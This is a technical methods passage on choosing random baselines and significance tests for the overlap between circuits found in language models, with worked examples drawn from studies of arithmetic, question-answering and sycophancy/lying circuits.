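Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) did compute the expected overlap in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, but for circuits made of much smaller units, the individual parameters of the smallest GPT-2 model. They trained a mask for each task, much as Csordás and colleagues did, but stopped once the mask reached a preset size. The tasks were classification problems built from statements about categories ("a cat is a kind of animal"), eight sets of grammatical contrasts, and five sets of questions about behaviour such as risk aversion. For the five tasks whose accuracy they list, masks that kept 5% of the parameters were 84% to 97% accurate.

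If two masks each keep 5% of the parameters at random, any parameter in the first has a 5% chance of being in the second, so the expected overlap is 5% of either mask. Ge and colleagues checked this by comparing nine of their task masks with a random mask, and every overlap was within 0.03 percentage points of 5%. Masks for two different tasks overlapped by 13% to 18%.

This overlap is well above chance, and a significance test would add nothing. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, so the standard deviation of the overlap under the uniform null is below 0.01 percentage points. Even an overlap of 5.1% would be more than ten standard deviations above expectation.

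The overlap is still modest, with over 80% of each mask lying outside the other. An overlap of 13–18% corresponds to an IoU of 0.07–0.10 and a Kuncheva index of 0.08–0.14.

Ge and colleagues also trained masks that kept half the parameters, for three of the tasks. These overlapped by 58–61%, where chance predicts 50%. Whether that is more or less sharing than in the 5% masks depends on the effect size:

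| Size of each mask | Overlap found | Expected overlap | Observed over expected | Kuncheva's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of parameters | 13–18% | 5% | 2.6–3.6 | 0.08–0.14 |
| 50% of parameters | 58–61% | 50% | 1.16–1.22 | 0.16–0.22 |

The small masks share more than the large ones when measured by the ratio, but less when measured by the index. The index is the fairer comparison between sizes because the ratio could have reached 20 for the small masks but only 2 for the large ones. Three tasks are still too few to show that sharing rises with mask size, particularly as one of them, risk aversion, also had higher overlaps than most among the 5% masks.

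The masks are clearly not drawn uniformly. For one of the grammar tasks, the 5% mask appears to keep 37% of the parameters in the LayerNorm layers, which rescale vectors before other parts of the network read them, but only 4% of the attention parameters and 5% of the MLP parameters. Two masks with these proportions would overlap more in the LayerNorm layers than the uniform null predicts. This barely changes the total overlap here, because those layers hold only about 38,000 of the 124 million parameters. Even if both masks kept exactly the same LayerNorm parameters, these would make up less than 2% of the parameters the masks share.

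## Random baselines that keep layer, component type and connectivity

The uniform null allows the heads of circuit B to lie anywhere in the model, but the circuits that discovery methods return tend to concentrate in certain layers. They also contain far more MLP blocks than uniform draws would, and they have to connect the input to the output. Two circuits can therefore overlap more than the uniform null predicts just because they share these general properties.

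### Layers and component types

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* compares 72 heads for sycophancy with 72 for lying in Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 80 layers of 64 heads. The 48 shared heads are all in the last 30 layers. If both full sets came from those layers, the average overlap expected by chance would be 2.7 heads, instead of the 1.0 expected across the whole model. This difference hardly matters for an observed overlap of 48, but it would matter for an overlap of four or five.

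Component type can have a larger effect. Li and Subramani find that the vast majority of components shared by two task circuits are MLP blocks, although heads are much more numerous. In Hanna and colleagues' 2025 study, every circuit included every MLP block.

Preserving component type in a random baseline can raise the expected overlap. GPT-2 medium has 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks. Merullo and colleagues reported a Greater-Than circuit in this model with nine heads and nine MLP blocks, and a circuit for naming a capital with seven heads and nine MLP blocks. Uniform draws of 18 and 16 components from all 408 would share 0.7 on average. Draws that keep nine MLP blocks in each circuit would share 3.5, nearly all of them MLP blocks.

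### The stratified null

Randomising only within groups allows for such differences. Suppose group g has N_g components, of which a_g belong to circuit A and b_g to circuit B. The stratified null keeps all these counts and treats every choice of b_g components from the group as equally likely. Each group is then a small uniform null of its own, with an expected shared count of a_g b_g / N_g, and the expected total is the sum:

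$$E[S] = \sum_g \frac{a_g b_g}{N_g}$$

The draws in different groups are independent, so the variances add up too:

$$\text{Var}(S) = \sum_g b_g\,\frac{a_g}{N_g}\left(1-\frac{a_g}{N_g}\right)\frac{N_g-b_g}{N_g-1}$$

A group with a single component contributes no variance, because there is nothing to shuffle.

In the running example, circuits of 40 and 20 heads share 10 of a model's 400. Suppose both circuits lie entirely within the same 100 heads, perhaps those in the last quarter of the layers. The expected number of shared heads is then 40 × 20 / 100 = 8, with a standard deviation of about 2, so sharing 10 is unremarkable. If instead three quarters of each circuit lie in those 100 heads and the rest among the other 300, the expected number is 30 × 15 / 100 + 10 × 5 / 300 = 4.7.

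| Position of the two circuits | Expected shared heads | Standard deviation | p-value for 10 shared | Kuncheva's index, using this expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the model (uniform null) | 2 | 1.3 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.44 |
| Three quarters of each in the same 100 heads | 4.7 | 1.7 | 0.003 | 0.35 |
| All of both in the same 100 heads | 8 | 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The stratified expectation equals the uniform one plus a term for how far the two circuits concentrate in the same groups:

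$$\sum_g \frac{a_g b_g}{N_g} = \frac{ab}{N} + \sum_g N_g\left(\frac{a_g}{N_g}-\frac{a}{N}\right)\left(\frac{b_g}{N_g}-\frac{b}{N}\right)$$

When both circuits lie in the same 100 heads, the extra term is 6, with 4.5 coming from those 100 heads, where both circuits are dense, and 1.5 from the 300 that neither uses. When the circuits concentrate in different groups, the term is negative. Expected overlap is then lower under the stratified null than under the uniform one, so a modest shared count can be more surprising than it first appears.

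A permutation test gives the p-value:

1. Divide the components into groups, and count how many in each group belong to A and how many to B.
2. Leave A as it is. In each group, replace B's members with the same number of components drawn at random from that group.
3. Count the components that A shares with the redrawn B.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Count the draws that share at least as many components as the real circuits. Add one, and divide by the number of draws plus one.

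Adding one treats the real arrangement as one of the possible draws, so the p-value can never be zero. With 10,000 draws, it cannot fall below about 0.0001, however strong the overlap. The mean count across the draws estimates the count expected by chance. This mean is worth reporting alongside the p-value because every effect size that corrects for chance depends on it.

A null model should match the real circuits' selection rule as well as their group sizes. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), many attention heads had identical scores. Overlap was high when a fixed rule chose among tied heads and fell sharply when the choice was random. If the real circuits break ties by a fixed rule but the null breaks them at random, overlap caused by the rule would look like sharing. The same study found size-matched random baselines of 0.75 to 0.77 for connections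 in a model with 75% of its weights set to zero, so a measured overlap of 0.75 there would be no higher than chance.

Researchers sometimes restrict their random draws for one test but not for another. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) examines the heads that a model relies on when a prompt contradicts its memorised knowledge, before and after instruction tuning. As a control for ablating the selected heads, it ablates random heads from the same upper half of the layers. But its null for the overlap between the heads selected before and after tuning draws from all layers. If both sets of heads lay in the upper half, restricting this null in the same way would double the expected number of shared heads.

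### Edges, paths and rewiring

A random baseline for edge circuits must preserve more than layer groups, because two circuits that use the same nodes are more likely to share edges. A toy graph of 50 ordered nodes, with one edge from each node to every later one, has 1,225 edges. Two circuits of 100 edges drawn uniformly from this graph share 8.2 edges on average.

Now suppose that each circuit's 100 edges run among only 20 nodes. There are 190 possible edges among 20 nodes, so each circuit contains 53% of its possible edges. An edge between two nodes that both circuits use has a 28% chance of belonging to both circuits, and no other edge can be shared. If the circuits use the same 20 nodes, they share 53 edges on average, and if they have 10 nodes in common, they share 12.5.

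When the two sets of nodes are independent random draws, the average overlap is still 8.2 edges, but the standard deviation rises from 2.6 under the uniform null to about 4.3, because a single shared node can create several shared edges. A test that treats edges as independent draws therefore produces p-values that are too small even in this case.

A simple correction is to apply the stratified null with one group for each source node. If a node has 60 outgoing edges, of which A contains 30 and B contains 20, the expected overlap under the null is 10 edges from that node. This preserves the number of edges leaving each node in each circuit, but not the number entering it.

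Degree-preserving rewiring, a common null model in network science, scrambles the connections between a circuit's nodes but keeps each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges. It takes two circuit edges, u → v and x → y, and replaces them with u → y and x → v, provided that the model has both new edges and the circuit contains neither already. Many such exchanges produce one rewired circuit. Repeating the whole process and counting the edges that each rewired circuit shares with the other task's circuit gives the null distribution.

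If every edge of the original circuit lies on a path from the input to the logits, rewiring also preserves this property. An edge that isn't on such a path can't affect the circuit's output. In the original circuit, every node except the input has an incoming edge and every node except the logits has an outgoing one, and both remain true after rewiring. Because the graph has no loops, following edges backwards from any point must end at the input, and following them forwards must end at the logits.

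Another method builds random circuits from whole paths. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) start with an empty circuit and add paths generated by random walks from the embeddings to the logits until the circuit has at least k edges. They draw 100 such circuits for each comparison. They used this procedure to test whether published circuits are unusually faithful and whether removing them does unusual damage, not to measure overlap between tasks. A researcher could adapt it to produce an overlap null by generating a random circuit to match the size of each task's circuit, counting the edges the random circuits share, and repeating.

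Shi and colleagues' results depend on what the random circuits may contain. The published circuits for IOI and Greater-Than were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. For all four circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained transformers, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random one of the same size built from edges outside the published circuit. When the random circuits could also include the published circuit's edges, this no longer held for every task.

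Hanna and colleagues (2025) cite this work as a precedent for choosing edges uniformly at random, but its random circuits consist of paths. In their appendix, they present the hypergeometric distribution as "one way" to model chance overlap. Their edge overlaps could be significant under that model without exceeding those between random circuits built from paths.

The expected overlap under a path-based null depends on the rule for choosing paths. In the toy graph, suppose each step goes to any later node with equal probability. The last node before the output then lies on half of the sampled paths, and the first node after the input lies on one in 49. The paths average 4.5 edges, and two independent paths share an average of 0.38 edges, about 23 times as many as two sets of that average size drawn uniformly from all edges. If every path is equally likely instead, each intermediate node lies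 on half of the paths, and the average path has 25 edges. Neither rule necessarily reproduces the layers that real circuits use, so a researcher should compare the layers in the random circuits with those in the real ones before relying on the result.

### The heads for sycophancy and lying

The sycophancy prompts in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, a 2026 preprint by Manay Pandey, contain a right or wrong answer to a trivia question, followed by "Am I correct?" The lying prompts ask whether a statement is true or false. Each task has 200 pairs of prompts, and the tasks use different questions. For each task, Pandey keeps the K heads whose outputs differ most between the right and wrong versions, where K is √N rounded up.

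With this choice of K, the expected shared count K²/N is close to 1 in every model, so the ratio of observed to expected is close to the observed shared count. If the same fraction of the K heads is shared in every model, the ratio grows with √N.

| Model | Heads (N) | K | Shared | Shared fraction | Observed over expected | Kuncheva's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 87% | 12 | 0.86 |
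| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 | 74% | 25 | 0.73 |
| Phi-4 | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 16 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 72 | 48 | 67% | 47 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 | 79% | 56 | 0.79 |

The ratio rises from 12 in Gemma-2-2B to 56 in Llama-3.1-70B, while the shared fraction falls from 87% to 79%. Phi-4 has a higher ratio than Gemma-2-2B, although its shared fraction is less than half as large. The ratio's ceiling of N/K rises with model size, so it can't show whether larger models share more. Pandey reports the fraction for this reason.

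For the stratified null, Pandey shuffled the heads within each layer 10,000 times. The p-value was below 0.0001 in all eight models with reported results, so the tendency of both tasks to use certain layers does not alone explain the overlap in those models. The eight do not include Phi-4, which has the lowest shared fraction, although Pandey says elsewhere in the preprint that the test covered every model.

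The preprint gives p-values for this null but no expected counts, so it is unclear how much of the overlap the layers account for. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers of eight heads. Suppose that each task's top 15 heads were spread over the same five layers, three in each. The stratified null would then expect 5 × 9/8 = 5.6 shared heads. Thirteen shared heads would still be significant (p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁶), but the ratio of observed to expected would fall from 12 to 2.3. Calculating the actual ratio would require the number of top heads in each layer for each task.

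Pandey also compared sycophancy with other tasks in Gemma-2-2B. A factual question-answering task that involved judging correctness shared 13 of 15 heads with sycophancy. When the task didn't involve that judgement, the overlap dropped to 5 of 15. Unrelated control tasks on sentiment and topic produced overlaps four to seven times the uniform expectation.

Five shared heads are 4.6 times the expected 1.08. Under the uniform null, the probability of at least five is

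$$P(S \ge 5) = \sum_{i=5}^{15}\frac{\binom{15}{i}\binom{193}{15-i}}{\binom{208}{15}} \approx 0.0019$$

A researcher who ran only this comparison could have reported significant sharing between sycophancy and a task chosen because it lacked the supposed common ingredient. In the hypothetical five-layer arrangement, five shared heads would be slightly fewer than expected. The difference between 13 and five is therefore much more informative than how far either number is from the uniform null.

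It also weakens one of the preprint's other results. When the prompt instructs Gemma-2-2B to lie, six of the top 15 heads are also top heads for sycophancy. Pandey counts this as evidence that the tasks use the same heads, but the overlap is only one head more than for the control without a correctness judgement. The case is much stronger in Qwen3-8B, where instructed lying and sycophancy share 25 of 34 heads.

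A control task can also produce an overlap many times larger than expected by chance. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Pandey compared each task's top 100 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the layer's activations down into 65,536 features. Sycophancy and lying share 41 of their top 100, or 269 times the number expected by chance. Sycophancy and sentiment, the control, share 24, or 157 times the expected number. More than half of the overlap between sycophancy and lying could therefore arise between tasks with much less in common.

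The uniform null can fail badly, as it does for Gemma-3-27B, which is not in the main comparison. The model's two tasks share eight of their top 15 heads, 70.5 times the expected number, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. But heads in the first layer have outputs about 100 times larger than those in other layers, so they dominate both rankings. If each task's 15 heads were drawn at random from the 32 in the first layer, the tasks would share seven on average, and the p-value for sharing eight would be 0.37. Pandey found almost no agreement between the directions that the top heads write for the two tasks, attributed the overlap to the scale of the first layer, and excluded the model from the analysis of individual heads.

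Scores based on output size may favour the same heads in less obvious ways. Pandey repeated the comparison in three of the smaller models using activation patching. The overlap was 10 of 15 in Gemma-2-2B and three of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, where ranking by output size had given 21 of 32. Shuffling within layers would not remove a bias towards particular heads in a layer, because the null treats all heads in a layer as interchangeable.

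### Real sharing that stratification can remove

A null model can also be too strict. If two tasks rely on a common mechanism that occupies a few layers, part of what their circuits share is that both are concentrated in those layers. A layer-stratified null controls for that concentration and tests only whether the circuits share more heads within each layer than expected by chance.

In the version of the 400-head example where both circuits lie in the same 100 heads, they share 10 heads. Two would be expected under the uniform null, the common location accounts for six more, and the stratified test counts only the remaining two as excess overlap. The test can't determine whether the other six reflect a common mechanism, but circuits for other tasks can help. If circuits for unrelated tasks also concentrate in those 100 heads, the common location is little evidence of a link between these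 two circuits. If other circuits lie elsewhere, the common location is evidence of a link, and stratifying by layer discards that evidence.

Smaller groups make the problem worse. A transformer has one MLP block per layer, so grouping components by both layer and type puts each MLP block in its own group. The null can't move it, so every shared MLP block counts as expected. Two circuits consisting of the same 10 MLP blocks would have an expected overlap of 10 and a p-value of 1. Using wider bands of layers, such as the early, middle and late thirds of the model, would let the null move MLP blocks within each band. Degree-preserving rewiring has a similar limit. It can show that two circuits connect their nodes in the same way, but it keeps every node in place, so it can't test whether the circuits share more nodes than expected by chance.

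A non-significant result under a stratified null is therefore weak evidence that two tasks have separate mechanisms. If both circuits lay within the same 100 heads, they would have to share at least 12 of the smaller circuit's 20 heads for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Reporting the expected count under both the uniform and the stratified null would show how much of an overlap depends on location. Choosing the groups before looking at the overlap would also help, because a researcher who tries several groupings can usually find one that makes a moderate overlap look significant or ordinary.

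## Components that recur in most circuits and baselines that allow for them

A stratified null treats all heads in a layer as interchangeable, but some components matter for far more tasks than others. Importance scores can have a heavy tail, with a few components scoring well above the rest. If the same few score highest for almost every task, they will appear in almost every circuit, and most pairs of circuits will share them.

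*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that first-layer components in GPT-2 small rank highly when the IOI circuit is traced, but rank just as highly on unrelated prompts, where the circuit's own heads receive much less credit. The paper's hypothesis is that first-layer components act like a bias term, a constant that contributes to every prompt. Edges may behave similarly. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, suggest that a small set of edges may contribute heavily to several of their tasks.

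### Expected overlap with unequal propensities

A component's inclusion propensity is the probability that it enters the circuit of an arbitrary task. Let p_i be this probability for a circuit the size of A, and q_i for a circuit the size of B. If component i enters the two circuits independently, it belongs to both with probability p_i q_i, and the expected shared count is the sum over all components:

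$$E[S] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i q_i$$

The propensities add up to the expected circuit sizes a and b, so their averages are a/N and b/N. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which gives

$$E[S] = N\left(\frac{a}{N}\cdot\frac{b}{N} + \text{Cov}(p,q)\right) = \frac{ab}{N} + N\,\text{Cov}(p,q)$$

The term ab/N is the expected count under the uniform null. The covariance is positive when components that tend to enter circuits like A also tend to enter circuits like B, which can happen without any link between the two tasks.

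In the 400-head example, suppose ten heads belong to every circuit. Circuit A then has 30 other heads and circuit B has 10, all drawn from the remaining 390. The expected shared count is 10 + 30 × 10 / 390 ≈ 10.8, so the observed 10 is slightly below expectation. The covariance term accounts for 8.8 of the 10.8.

The ten heads can have a large effect without being in every circuit. The table varies their propensity and spreads the rest of each circuit evenly over the other 390 heads.

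| Propensity of each of the ten heads | Expected shared heads | Probability of sharing at least 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as every other head | 2.0 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50% | 3.8 | 0.003 |
| 80% | 7.4 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 10.8 | 1 |

If the two sets of propensities are proportional to each other, the formula simplifies to

$$E[S] = \frac{ab}{N}\left(1 + \text{CV}^2\right)$$

where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the propensities divided by their mean. A CV of 2 would multiply the expected overlap by five, which is the ratio of observed to expected in the example. The stratified null is a special case in which all components in a group have the same propensity.

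### Overlap between six mostly unrelated tasks

Li and Subramani provide the best evidence of how far recurring components can inflate overlap. Their six tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. Only the two ARC sets are closely related, but the average IoU between the six tasks' EAP-IG circuits is 0.56, far above the 0.05 or so expected from uniform draws of the same sizes.

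Li and Subramani use matched random sets as controls for ablation, but they don't calculate a chance level for IoU, although their published counts make this possible. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and the other five circuits contain about 21 on average. Under a null that preserves component type, the expected number of shared components is therefore about 24 × 21 / 26 = 19, and the observed average is 20. Almost all of this overlap arises because EAP-IG selects most of the model's MLP blocks for every task.

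Component type explains less in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks. Its circuits average 58 components, and pairs of them share 30. The expected overlap is five under the uniform null and 16 under the null that preserves component type. Seventeen components (14 MLP blocks and three heads) belong to all six circuits. If every circuit had to include those 17 and the rest were drawn at random within each type, the expected overlap would be 21. This baseline overstates what recurrence can explain, because the 17 come from the same circuits whose overlap is being tested, but it still leaves nine shared components per pair unexplained.

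The three heads appear to do general work. One directs 76% of its attention to the marker that begins the text, a pattern known as an attention sink. The other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the current task, such as the digits in an addition problem or the answer labels in a multiple-choice question.

Li and Subramani also tested whether the circuits were specific to their tasks. For each task, they measured how much accuracy dropped when they zeroed the task's own circuit, then when they zeroed each of the other five tasks' circuits. The specificity gap is the drop from the task's own circuit minus the average drop from the others. For EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the gap averaged 0.7 percentage points, so removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as removing the task's own. For circuits of individual MLP neurons, it averaged 29.4 points. Replacing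 activations with their averages instead of zero gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 36.1 points.

The gap for components is small partly because the circuits contain so many MLP blocks. Every EAP-IG circuit in Llama-3.2-3B includes more than half of the model's MLP blocks, and the addition circuit includes all 28. Removing that many would probably disable the model on any task. The addition circuit also shows that component circuits can have a task-specific part. When Li and Subramani restricted each circuit to components that recurred on every prompt, then removed those found only in the addition circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% on average.

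### Neuron circuits and near-zero IoU

Neuron circuits have an IoU close to zero for nearly every pair of tasks except the two ARC sets, but the counts for Llama-3.2-3B show that neurons do recur across tasks. The table compares the addition circuit with the other five, using averages over the five.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Components in the model | 700 | 229,376 |
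| Size of the addition circuit | 57 | 916 |
| Average size of the other circuits | 58 | 2,328 |
| Average shared count | 26 | 51 |
| Expected under the uniform null | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Observed over expected | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Highest ratio the circuit sizes allow | 12 | 72 |

The overlap for addition is 5.5 times what uniform chance predicts in both cases. The neuron circuits overlap far less than they could, because their maximum possible ratio is 72.

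Unequal circuit sizes also limit the neuron IoU. The circuit for ARC Challenge has 200 neurons and the one for the colour questions has 6,767, so their IoU cannot exceed 0.03. The other five circuits contain an average of 74 of the 200 ARC Challenge neurons. Even if the ARC Easy circuit contained all 200, the remaining four would have to contain about 42 of them on average, 16 times the number expected by chance. The specificity gap is therefore better evidence that neuron circuits differ between tasks than the near-zero IoU is.

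### Recurrence due to the method and recurrence due to the model

Some components may recur because of the discovery method. The circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching find for the same task have an IoU of only 0.23, which suggests that each method tends to select particular components. In Gemma 2 2B, the components that two tasks share make up about three quarters of the union under EAP-IG but only about a third under relevance patching. *Weight Patching* (2026), which localises behaviour differently, finds limited overlap among the top-ranked heads and neurons for six instruction-following tasks. An inclusion propensity therefore describes a component under a particular method and can't be assumed to hold under another.

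Recurrence could also be a real and useful property of the model. Discussing their own results, Li and Subramani point out that treating overlap as a failure assumes that circuits for different tasks ought to be distinct. Training may instead produce general operations, such as retrieving an item from the prompt, that a model applies to many tasks. Such reuse could help the model generalise, and the shared components would then be worth studying in their own right.

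A baseline that uses propensities counts all general-purpose sharing as expected, so it can't be used to tell whether the method or the model is responsible for that sharing. Overlap above this baseline is evidence of a link between the two particular tasks. If the overlap only matches the baseline, it is compatible with both tasks relying on the same general-purpose components.

### Propensities estimated from control tasks

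The simplest way to allow for recurring components is to find circuits for other tasks and count how many components each shares with A. The average of these counts replaces ab/N as the expected overlap. If A shares 10 heads with B and 8 to 12 with each of the circuits for 20 unrelated tasks, its overlap with B is typical.

This comparison also gives a p-value. If B has no special link to A, it is as likely as any of the M control circuits to have the largest overlap with A, so B ranks first with probability 1/(M + 1). Reaching p = 0.05 requires at least 19 controls. A study with six tasks has only four controls for each pair, so its smallest possible p-value is 0.2.

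A researcher can also estimate each component's propensity as the fraction of control circuits that contain it. Summing the squares of these fractions overestimates the expected overlap between two new circuits, because the same sampling error enters twice. Suppose there are ten control circuits of 20 heads, and ten heads belong to all of them. Two such circuits share 10.3 heads on average, but the summed squares would give about 11.2. Averaging the shared count over all pairs of control circuits avoids this bias. The fractions also assign zero propensity to any component absent from every control circuit, although it could still enter a circuit for another task.

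The controls need the same discovery method and circuit size as the tasks being compared. They should also match those tasks in several other respects:

- **Format.** *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of one task that differed in syntax, subject domain or complexity. The average IoU of their top 5% of edges ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, model and type of variation. A control in a different format could therefore overlap less with A for that reason alone, which would make B look more closely related than it is.
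- **Prompt length.** Li and Subramani add up each component's score over all token positions. A longer prompt contributes more terms to this sum and may favour different components.
- **Metric.** The difference between the logits of two names cancels anything that raises both equally. The log-probability of the correct answer, which Li and Subramani use, does not. The two metrics can therefore rank components differently on identical prompts.

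Prompt format matters less for some kinds of component. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* identifies attention heads that it calls lexical task heads, and finds that two styles of prompt for the same task share 73% of them on average. Unrelated tasks often use different ones. A control with a different format would therefore still be informative for these heads.

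Format may explain some of the differences in overlap among Li and Subramani's tasks. The colour questions and both ARC sets are multiple-choice, and their corrupted prompts all rearrange the answer options. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit for each of these three tasks shares an average of 32 to 34 components with the other tasks' circuits, compared with 26 to 29 for the remaining three tasks. This could reflect the common format, a shared mechanism for choosing among options, or the close relationship between the two ARC sets.

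Kisako and colleagues designed their tasks to separate format from the operation required. In one task, the model calculates an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3". In another, it calculates the same expression written in words. In a third, it sees the expression in numerals and spells it out. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for ten tasks in five models, with 500 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts per task. In the two 8-billion-parameter models they present in detail, the two calculation circuits have a relatively high edge IoU, although the prompts use different vocabulary. The circuits for calculating and spelling out are not notably similar, although their inputs contain the same expressions.

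The spelling task is still an imperfect control. Kisako and colleagues score only the first token of the answer, so the model just has to turn the first numeral into a word. Qwen3-8B does this with 100% accuracy, compared with 91% for the calculation in numerals. So the tasks differ in difficulty and in how much of the input the model needs, as well as in whether they require arithmetic.

A control can also be too similar to A and B. If it uses the mechanism that A and B supposedly share, as the correctness-judging control for sycophancy may have done, its high overlap with A will raise the baseline and hide the effect.

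### A table of components and tasks

A researcher can record the circuits for many tasks in one table, with a row for each component and a column for each task. An entry is 1 if the component belongs to that task's circuit and 0 otherwise. Each row total is the number of circuits that contain that component, and each column total is the size of that task's circuit.

Ecologists use the same kind of table for species and islands. They have long debated whether species that seldom occur together are competing or whether chance could produce the pattern. *Non-Uniform Sampling of Fixed Margin Binary Matrices* (2020) traces the null-model approach to Connor and Simberloff, who kept the number of species on each island fixed, among other constraints. Their model set off a feud over whether the constraints were appropriate, which statistic to test, and how to interpret the result.

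The null model now in common use keeps every row and column total and treats all tables with those totals as equally likely. If the table records which components appear in which circuits, a component that appears in most circuits still does so in every random table, but which circuits those are can change.

As *Spectral Gap for the Binary Fixed-Margin Swap Chain* (2026) notes, this null also arises from the Rasch model, which psychologists use to analyse test answers. Applied to circuits, the Rasch model gives component i a general usefulness α_i and task j a general tendency β_j to have a large circuit. If π_ij is the probability that component i enters the circuit for task j, then

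$$\log\frac{\pi_{ij}}{1-\pi_{ij}} = \alpha_i + \beta_j$$

Nothing in this model links a particular component to a particular task. Multiplying the probabilities of all the entries shows that the probability of a whole table is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\sum_i \alpha_i k_i + \sum_j \beta_j n_j\right)$$

where k_i is the total of row i and n_j the total of column j. Tables with the same totals therefore have the same probability, whatever the values of α and β. This makes it possible to test the model without estimating any propensities.

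The classic way to generate random tables is to swap components between circuits. Each swap takes one component that is in circuit A but not in circuit B, and another that is in B but not in A, and exchanges them. Both circuits keep their sizes, and both components stay in the same number of circuits. *The Babe Ruth Algorithm* (2014) reports that the most common procedure attempts 30,000 swaps before it produces its first random table. Swapping can be slow when the totals are small, according to *The Snake Algorithm* (2026). This is likely to matter for neuron or edge circuits, because most neurons and edges belong to few circuits or none.

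### Overlaps that the fixed-total null cannot test

This null is useless for two tasks because the p-value is 1 whatever the overlap. A component belongs to both circuits exactly when its row total is 2, so keeping the row totals also keeps the overlap. In the 400-head example, ten rows have a total of 2, 40 have a total of 1, and 350 have a total of 0. Randomizing the table can change which of those 40 heads belong to A and which to B, but A and B always share ten heads.

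With more tasks, the overlap of a particular pair can vary but the average cannot. A component in k_i circuits is shared by k_i(k_i − 1)/2 pairs of tasks, so

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} S_{jl} = \sum_i \frac{k_i(k_i-1)}{2}$$

where S_jl is the number of components shared by tasks j and l. The right-hand side depends only on the row totals. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, every random table for Li and Subramani's six tasks would have the same average overlap of about 30 components. The null therefore can't show whether 30 is high, only whether some pairs share more than others, given how often each component occurs.

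Average IoU can change slightly even when the total amount of sharing is fixed, because IoU isn't proportional to the shared count. Such a change reflects only how the sharing is distributed among the pairs, so it is a poor reason to use average IoU as a test statistic.

Because the total is fixed, differences from the expected counts must add up to zero. If the two ARC circuits share many more components than expected, some other pairs must share fewer. An overlap below expectation is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps two tasks separate, especially with few tasks.

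For a single pair, the test statistic can be the shared count itself. Roberts and Stone (1990), in *Island-sharing by archipelago species*, based their test on the number of islands that two species share. A test of the whole table needs a statistic that can vary when the total is fixed. One is the C-score, which ecologists define for two species as the number of sites only the first occupies multiplied by the number only the second occupies. For circuits it becomes

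$$C_{AB} = (a-s)(b-s) = 30 \times 10 = 300$$

The formula contains s², so its average over all pairs depends on how unevenly sharing is distributed among them. *Guild Structure in Coral Reef Fishes* compares the average C-score for fish on reef patches with the averages from 10,000 random tables that keep both sets of totals. The same procedure would show whether a set of tasks contains groups whose circuits are unusually similar.

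### Faster approximations

Generating thousands of large tables takes time, so researchers have developed approximations. One approximation keeps the totals only on average. It gives each entry its own probability, treats the entries as independent, and calculates the distribution of the shared count from the products p_i q_i. *Comparing Alternatives to the Fixed Degree Sequence Model* (2021) tested four alternatives to the exact null and recommended one of this kind when the exact null is impractical.

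Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, compared an approximation of this kind and the hypergeometric test with the exact null on data from genomics, international trade and food science. The hypergeometric test reproduced the variance of the shared count well, but not its expected value. They show that the leading correction to the expected value depends on how unequal the row totals are, and it has the same form as the factor 1 + CV² above. This correction is accurate only when the table is sparse, so it can fail for components that enter nearly every circuit.

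### Intersections of three or more circuits

Comparing more circuits at once makes the uniform null less realistic. For m circuits of sizes n_1 to n_m, it expects the number of components common to all of them to be

$$E[S_m] = N\prod_{j=1}^{m}\frac{n_j}{N}$$

Three circuits of 20 heads drawn at random from the 400-head model would share 0.05 heads on average. If ten heads belong to every circuit and the rest are drawn at random, the three would share slightly more than ten on average, about 200 times as many. For two circuits of that size, the ratio is only about ten.

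The effect is much larger in Llama-3.2-3B. For Li and Subramani's six circuits, the expected number of common components under the uniform null is 0.0002, and the observed 17 is about 70,000 times larger. A null that preserves each circuit's number of heads and number of MLP blocks raises the expected number to 3.3, nearly all of them MLP blocks. The observed 14 common MLP blocks are still well above this and close to the maximum possible of 16, the number in the circuit with the fewest. The six circuits therefore tend to contain the same MLP blocks, beyond the overlap expected from how many each contains.

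Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2015), in *Efficient Test and Visualization of Multi-Set Intersections*, give an exact test for intersections of several sets that assumes uniform and independent draws. They also simulated violations of that assumption by drawing sets of 200, 300 and 400 elements with some elements more likely to be chosen. In a population of 1,000 where a tenth of the elements were favoured, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% once those elements were 1.4 times as likely to enter a set as the others. The effect was negligible in large populations where less than 5% of the elements were favoured.

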